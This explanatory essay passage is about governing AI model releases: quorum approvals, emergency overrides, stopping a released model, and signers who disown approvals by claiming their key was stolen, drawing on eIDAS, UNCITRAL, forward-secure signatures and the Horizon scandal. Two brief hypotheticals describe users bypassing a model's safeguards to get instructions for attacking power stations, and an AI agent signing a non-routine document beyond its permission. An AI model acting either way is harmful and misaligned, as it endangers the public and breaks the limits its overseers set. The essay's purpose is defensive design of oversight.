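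1. Two keyholders sign a request that names the model, the change and the harm it is meant to prevent. One must be the head of safety or their deputy, and the other a director.
2. The release system immediately sends the request to every keyholder and to an outside auditor.
3. The change takes effect for 72 hours. If a full quorum has not approved it by then, the system returns to the version chosen in advance.
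4. Within two weeks, the directors who did not sign review the decision, and they sign their conclusions.

The log would record the request, reasons and review for each override alongside the ordinary approvals. The auditor would count the overrides, because a company that used one every month would in effect have replaced its approval rule with a weaker one.

The chief executive is the person most likely to describe a commercial deadline as an emergency. A rival's launch on 11 March might feel like one. The override should therefore apply only to models that have already passed a full approval, which excludes the model that scored 14 on 3 March, whatever the stated reason. This rule would occasionally delay a new model that could have done some urgent good, but with deputies and two directors, the wait for a quorum would usually be short.

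### One person to stop, several to release

Releasing a model should require several people, but any one keyholder should be able to stop it, mainly because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release. If a director wrongly switches off a model, a quorum can restore it the next day. If the company wrongly releases one, people may have used it to do harm by then, and if the company published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

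*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group acts more often than it should when any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member tends to decide. A rule that let any of the five keyholders release a model would have this fault, and so does a rule that lets any of them stop one, since the most anxious keyholder will decide and the company will stop some models needlessly.

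Whether that is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the five keyholders independently has a 30% chance of noticing when a released model is dangerous, and a 2% chance of mistakenly thinking it dangerous when it is safe.

| | Any one can stop the model | Any three must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of stopping a dangerous model | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Chance of stopping a safe model | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

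If one in a hundred released models is dangerous, letting one person stop a model catches about 0.7 more dangerous models for every hundred released, but also stops about 9.5 more safe ones. That rule is better if leaving a dangerous model running does more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless stop. This seems likely for a chatbot that could help with a cyberattack and that customers can do without for a day, but it is less clear for a model that hospitals use to read scans.

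Restarting a model is a release, so it should need the same quorum as any other release. A director's stop would last only until the head of safety, the chief executive and enough other directors had looked into it. A stop by the head of safety would last longer, because every quorum must include the head of safety. If the head of safety abused this power, the three directors could appoint someone else.

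### When the fix is a release

Suppose the company adds safeguards and releases the model in June with full approval. One Saturday, users discover wording that gets around the safeguards, and the model starts to explain how to attack power stations. Engineers have a fix by the evening, but it changes a released model, and the release system blocks anything that lacks a quorum's approval.

The head of safety can switch the model off immediately with one signature. If the older version does not have the flaw, the servers can go back to it without a new approval, because a quorum has already approved it.

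Some fixes can only make a model more restrictive. If a company adds a filter that only blocks answers, and leaves the weights and existing filters unchanged, customers cannot receive any answer the old system would have blocked. One person could safely be allowed to add such a filter. The release system can automatically check that the weights and existing filters are unchanged by comparing their hashes. The label "safety fix" alone would not be enough, since a chief executive could attach it to anything.

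Retraining the model to block the attack on power stations can make some other dangerous answer easier to get, so new weights need approval from a full quorum or the emergency override. The company can keep the old version switched off while it waits. Customers would then lose the service for a night or a weekend, which the company accepts when it chooses this rule.

The decision is harder when switching the model off would itself be dangerous. If hospitals and water companies were using it to detect intrusions, shutting it down on Saturday evening might expose them to the same attackers. Shutting it down would then no longer be the cautious choice, and the head of safety and a director would have to either use the override to install new weights after a few hours of testing or leave the flawed version running behind an added filter until Monday.

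## Disowning a record by claiming the key was stolen

The company in the example revokes a signing key as soon as its owner reports it missing. This protects a head of safety who loses a key, but it also helps a dishonest signer disown an approval. If a release goes wrong, the chief executive can claim that a thief signed the approval.

Repudiation is a signer's later denial of having made a signature. Some denials are true, but the signature can't show which, because a thief using the key produces exactly the signature the owner would. Accepting every denial lets executives disown approvals they gave, but a company that never accepts one may punish an employee for something an administrator signed with the employee's key.

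### What a valid signature proves

Vendors often advertise "non-repudiation", meaning that signers won't be able to deny their signatures. *The myth of non repudiation* (2012), in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, attributes this usage to some engineers and to marketing staff at electronic signature companies.

Lawyers use the word differently. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, point out that in law a person can always contest a signature, either as a forgery or as a genuine signature that somebody obtained by fraud or undue influence. To get from a valid signature on the approval of 10 March to a chief executive who must answer for it, an investigator has to establish four things:

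1. The chief executive's key made the signature.
2. Nobody else was using the key at the time.
3. The chief executive knew what the device was signing.
4. Nobody had deceived or forced the chief executive.

The mathematics settles only the first. At Bybit, the right people used the right keys, but they did not know what they were signing.

McCullagh and Caelli note that a witness can watch someone sign a paper document, whereas the authority that certifies who owns a digital key does so at another time and sees none of the signatures. They also doubt that a single bit labelled "non-repudiation" in the standard certificate format can add anything to the proof.

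### Who has to prove it

In common-law countries such as England and Australia, a person who relies on a disputed paper signature has to prove that it is genuine. They must show that this is more likely than not in a civil case, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case.

McCullagh and Caelli wanted the same rule for digital signatures. They objected to Article 13 of the UN's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national statutes, which lets a recipient treat a message as the sender's after properly applying an agreed checking procedure. In their reading, this leaves the supposed signer to prove a forgery, which would be impossible if a virus had copied the key from the signer's computer and then erased itself. The common-law rule instead leaves the recipient to prove that the signature is genuine, but the recipient cannot see into the signer's computer either.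 McCullagh and Caelli concluded that neither rule is fair unless people sign on a system that independent evaluators have checked.

UNCITRAL (2026), the UN trade law commission that drafted Article 13, reports that states have not widely enacted the article's disputed paragraphs, 3 to 6.

UNCITRAL also drafted the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), which has no express rule on who must prove a denied signature. It treats a signature as reliable if, among other things, only the signer controlled the key at the time, and it lets anyone bring evidence that the signature is unreliable. Someone relying on the chief executive's signature would probably first have to show that only the chief executive controlled the key, and national rules of evidence would decide the rest.

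The same law requires signers to take reasonable care of the key and to give notice "without undue delay" if they know or have good reason to suspect that somebody has compromised it. A signer who fails to do so bears the legal consequences, but is not necessarily treated as the author of the signature. A chief executive facing prosecution for a false statement would therefore rather admit to losing the device through carelessness, which may mean paying for the damage but is not an admission of having signed the statement.

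In the European Union, the eIDAS regulation gives a "qualified" signature, which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The 2014 text on EUR-Lex otherwise leaves the legal effect of signatures to national law, so who has to prove whether a denied signature is genuine depends on the country.

In *Judgment of the Court (Tenth Chamber) of 29 February 2024* (2024), the Court of Justice answered a Bulgarian court's question about how much a qualified electronic signature proves. According to *Qualified electronic signature*, a summary by the German software company intarsys, courts must give such a signature the weight that their national rules give a handwritten one. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, which intarsys also quotes, goes further and treats a verified qualified signature as apparently authentic unless the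 person denying it brings facts that raise serious doubt.

eIDAS does contain an article headed "burden of proof", but it has nothing to do with signers who deny signatures. In Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's edition with the 2024 amendments, the article makes a qualified provider prove that it was not negligent when its failures cause damage. The regulation also presumes that a company's qualified electronic seal shows correctly where a document came from. Personal signatures get no such presumption, so a developer might find its own seal harder to disown than its chief executive's signature.

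Safety approvals may fall outside both texts. The UN General Assembly's model law covers commercial activities and lets the parties vary its rules by agreement, while eIDAS leaves out trust services used only within a closed group. A developer's keyholders could well be such a group, so their contract with the company may matter more than either text.

### Day 40

Suppose the safety team's test of 3 March had gone well, with the model completing only four of the twenty tasks. Another team had run its own test for the chief executive, in which the model completed fourteen. The head of safety and the directors never heard about that other test.

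- Day −5 (5 March): the chief executive will later say that a thief had the key from this date.
- Day 0 (10 March): the head of safety, the chief executive and a director sign the release approval. The chief executive's part includes the statement that they know of no other result that would change the finding.
- Day 30 (9 April): attackers use the model to shut down a city's water supply, and investigators begin asking about other tests.
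- Day 40 (19 April): the chief executive reports the theft and denies having signed.

The company must now decide from what date to treat the key's signatures as invalid. It could use the claimed date, 5 March, or the date of the report, 19 April. It could also use the date of the report unless evidence from somebody other than the chief executive supports an earlier one.

| Rule | If the chief executive invented the theft | If the theft was real | Who can abuse the rule |
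| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe the claimed date | The chief executive escapes | The company rightly clears the chief executive | Any signer who regrets a signature |
| Count only from the report | The signature stands | The chief executive answers for a thief's statement | A thief who acts before the owner notices |
| Count from the report unless other evidence supports the claim | The signature stands, unless somebody has faked evidence | The company clears the chief executive if the thief left traces | Whoever controls the evidence |

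If a developer accepts the date a signer gives for the theft of a key, every approval becomes provisional, because the signer can wait to see how the release goes and then disown the signature by claiming an earlier theft. Rejecting only signatures made after the theft is reported gives certainty, which suits a bank that has to pay out on a signature today. But it would be harsh on a head of safety whose key an administrator had secretly used for a month.

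eIDAS comes closest to the rule that allows for other evidence. A provider must publish a revocation within 24 hours of the request, and the revocation takes effect on publication. The certificate behind the signature of 10 March therefore stays valid for that day, whatever the chief executive reports on 19 April. However, a qualified signature also has to come from a key that the signer can use under their sole control, so the chief executive can still argue about the facts.

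Software publishers face a similar choice of dates. Windows keeps accepting a program if an outside service timestamped it before the revocation date of the publisher's certificate. If the issuer sets this date too late, computers keep accepting malware signed by the thief, and if it sets the date too early, legitimate programs stop working. The standard format for revocation lists can hold both the revocation date and an earlier date on which the owner believes the key was compromised. A developer's signer roster could also record both dates, along with the evidence for the earlier one.

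Outside evidence should decide whether to believe a signer who claims the key was stolen. In an invented example, 100,000 approvals each led to some harm, and thieves forged 100 of them. Of the 100 people whose signatures were forged, 90 deny signing. Of the 99,900 real signers, 2%, or 1,998, also deny it. Only 90 of the 2,088 denials, about 4%, are true.

Now suppose that independent evidence of theft turns up for half of the true denials and 0.5% of the false ones. Then 45 true denials and about 10 false ones have evidence behind them, so a denial with evidence is true about 82% of the time. If dishonest signers could get the evidence faked one time in five, about 400 false denials would have evidence, and the figure would fall to 10%. A break-in report written by the chief executive's own IT department is therefore weak evidence, while an entry in a phone company's or hotel's log is much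 stronger.

The company should decide separately who answers for the approval and whether the model stays on sale. For the second decision, it should act on the chief executive's report immediately. If the chief executive never signed, the release never had a quorum, so the release system should withdraw the model until a new quorum approves it. Withdrawal protects users whether or not the chief executive signed. It also gives a chief executive who wanted the release a reason not to falsely deny signing.

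### Three separate keys or one shared key

When the three keyholders sign separately, the chief executive's claim that the key was stolen casts doubt on only one signature. The head of safety and the director still vouch for what they signed on 10 March. If their approvals also covered the chief executive's statement, those approvals can show that it was in the file that day.

The chief executive's behaviour after 10 March is also evidence. The model went on sale that day, which the company's rules did not allow without the chief executive's signature. A chief executive who knew they had not signed would surely have asked how it went on sale. In the law of agency, a person who learns of an unauthorised act in their name and goes along with it may become bound by it, which lawyers call ratification. The argument is weaker for a tester, who may not hear of each use of their results.

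Thieves would have needed three keys to forge the whole approval. If all three signers claimed theft, investigators would look for a common cause, such as the same infected program on every signer's laptop. A common cause like that usually leaves evidence.

Suppose that the five keyholders share one threshold key under a 3-of-5 rule. The theft of the chief executive's share alone would be a poor excuse for disowning a signature, because a thief could not sign with one share. The excuse is stronger if the chief executive can plausibly claim that somebody had the whole key, perhaps because the IT department created it and kept a copy.

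A claim of theft casts doubt on every signature ever made with the key. A thief who gets the key on 5 March can sign a new document and date it 1 January, so even signatures from before the theft are suspect unless someone can show when they were made. A company that had approved two models a month for three years would have 72 approvals in doubt. Any of the five could also say that the others had signed.

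A thief with the chief executive's personal key can also backdate approvals, but the older approvals carry two other people's signatures as well, so that key alone isn't enough to forge one. A shared key is harder to steal, but losing it does much more harm.

### Closing off the excuses

The cheapest countermeasure is to have an outside party timestamp the signed record. If the company does this on 10 March, the chief executive cannot credibly claim that somebody made the signature in April and backdated it. Under eIDAS, the date on a qualified timestamp is presumed accurate, so anyone who disputes it has to disprove it. The timestamp must come before the report of theft, because one from 20 April cannot show that the signature existed in March. Even an early timestamp does not rebut a claim that a thief made the signature on 10 March.

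Forward-secure signatures limit backdating without an outside service. In *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme*, Bellare and Miner (1999) divided a key's life into periods, such as days, with the same public key throughout. At the end of each period, the signing device calculates the next private key from the current one, then erases the current one. Recovering an earlier private key from a later one is infeasible.

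Their scheme relies on squaring. A toy version uses remainders after division by 77 and starts from the secret number 3:

1. The key for day 1 is 3² = 9.
2. The key for day 2 is 9² = 81, which becomes 4.
3. The key for day 3 is 4² = 16.
4. Squaring once more gives 256, which becomes 25. The signer publishes 25 as the public key.

A signature for day 2 proves that the signer knows a number that reaches 25 after two more squarings, without revealing the number. A thief who opens the device on day 3 finds 16 and can sign for that day. To forge a signature for day 2, the thief would need a square root of 16 in this arithmetic. With a divisor of 77, anyone can find one by trial. Bellare and Miner use a divisor hundreds of digits long that is the product of two secret primes, and finding square roots is then as hard as finding the primes.

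Under this scheme, the chief executive could not blame the approval of 10 March on someone who stole the key in April. But forward security protects only signatures made before a theft, and the chief executive says the theft happened on 5 March. A dishonest signer therefore has to claim that the theft came before the disputed signature, and explain a longer delay in reporting it. The scheme also depends on the device erasing old keys, since a signer who secretly kept one could still backdate documents.

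If a signing key cannot leave its hardware device, nobody can disown a signature by claiming that the key was secretly copied. A chief executive who disowns a signature but still has the device must explain who borrowed it and how that person knew the PIN. Some smart cards also count their signatures. If each approval included the count, a jump from 17 to 19 between consecutive approvals would show that the card had signed something nobody had filed.

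Even when a hardware device holds the key, a signer can have an honest reason to disown a signature. Malicious software on a laptop can request signatures from a connected device, and the device itself may be flawed. In 2017, researchers found that chips made by Infineon had generated weak keys, which let attackers work out some people's private keys from their public ones. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards that used these chips. The holder of such a card would have had a fair reason to question a signature, even if the card was still in a locked drawer.

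If every keyholder is notified whenever anyone uses a key, a keyholder's failure to object is some evidence that a signature is genuine. The chief executive would have received a notice on 10 March and had forty days to object. Someone outside the company's IT staff should send the notices, because IT staff could withhold one. A busy executive who gets many notices may also innocently ignore one, so each keyholder should also confirm a list of their recent signatures in person at board meetings, where someone who stole the key could not impersonate them. A chief executive who confirmed the list on day 20 would find it hard to claim on day 40 that a thief had made the signature.

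A contract can also require keyholders to report a missing device within a fixed time of noticing, such as four hours, which is more precise than the UN General Assembly's "without undue delay". But the clock starts only when the keyholder notices, and the chief executive will say that this was on day 40. Severe penalties would also backfire, because a head of safety who expects to be fired for losing a device may spend two days looking for it before telling anyone. Keyholders who report a loss promptly should therefore face no penalty, however careless they were.

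Witnessed signing comes closest to what McCullagh and Caelli admired in paper signatures. An outsider watches the chief executive sign, compares the hash on the device's screen with the hash of the record, and signs as a witness with their own key. This would be practical for a developer with a few approvals a month.

Witnesses fail when witnessing becomes routine. At DocX, an American company that processed mortgage papers, employees signed other people's names on documents, and notaries then certified them as if the named person had signed. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a scheme involving more than a million documents. An AI developer's witness should come from outside the company and attend only important approvals, so that the witness doesn't start certifying them automatically.

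### When somebody else used the key

Each of these measures also makes it harder for an honest person to disown a signature they did not make. The head of safety may have given an assistant the device and PIN during a holiday. An administrator may have reset the login that unlocks the key. An AI agent may have had permission to sign routine test logs and also signed one that was not routine. In each case the signature verifies, the timestamp is correct and the device has not left the building.

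A little-enacted paragraph of Article 13 of the 1996 Model Law would go as far as letting a recipient treat a message as the head of safety's if it came from someone, such as an assistant, whose relationship with the head of safety gave them access to the signing method. The recipient would lose this right only if they knew, or should have known, that the message was not the head of safety's. This rule invites abuse when the recipient is the company, because its chief executive can give the assistant orders.

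UNCITRAL's 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes an action by an automated system, such as an AI agent, to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. The rule covers only contracts, but UNCITRAL suggests that it could serve as a default for other electronic messages. The rule makes sense for a company that sends an agent out to buy things. It is much less clear that a safety employee "uses" an agent that the company chose, configured and told them to work with, and the better reading is that the company is the user.

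AI agents should have their own keys, listed on the signer roster as not counting towards a quorum. An agent's signature could then record that it prepared a document. If the document turned out to be false, investigators would see at once that no person had signed it.

### Horizon

The British Post Office's prosecutions show what can happen when an institution treats its own computer records of a person's actions as proof. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which showed shortfalls in many branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices of crimes such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself.

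Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, was one of them. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing more than £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

In a civil case brought by 555 people who had run branches, the High Court found in December 2019 that Horizon's faults had caused shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the older version of the system some of these changes could look like the subpostmaster's own. The Post Office had long denied this. In 2024, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

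Horizon did not rely on digital signatures, which would have made some of the remote changes easier to detect. The case resembles that of a company where an administrator can act under somebody else's name but the leaders insist that nobody can. The subpostmasters had to find faults in a system that only their accusers could inspect. A head of safety accused of signing "4 of 20" would be in the same position if the chief executive's staff kept the logs.

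English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from 2000, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was hard to satisfy and served little purpose. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

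The presumption covers only the machine. An English court could presume that a log correctly shows the head of safety's key signing at 9.14 on 10 March, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the head of safety used the key. A jury could easily treat the log as proof of that too.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases, citing Horizon. The consultation closed that April. No reform appears to have become law since, so the presumption seems to stand.

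An AI developer can set a fairer rule for internal disputes in its contract with keyholders, without waiting for Parliament. Criminal courts would ignore the rule, but boards and employment tribunals might take it into account. When a safety employee denies having signed something, the company would have to give the device logs, access records and list of administrators to an examiner both sides accept, within days. If records are missing, or if anyone else at the company could have used the key, the company would have to prove that the employee signed. The chief executive should not get the same benefit, because anyone who can give the administrators orders can also have the records removed.
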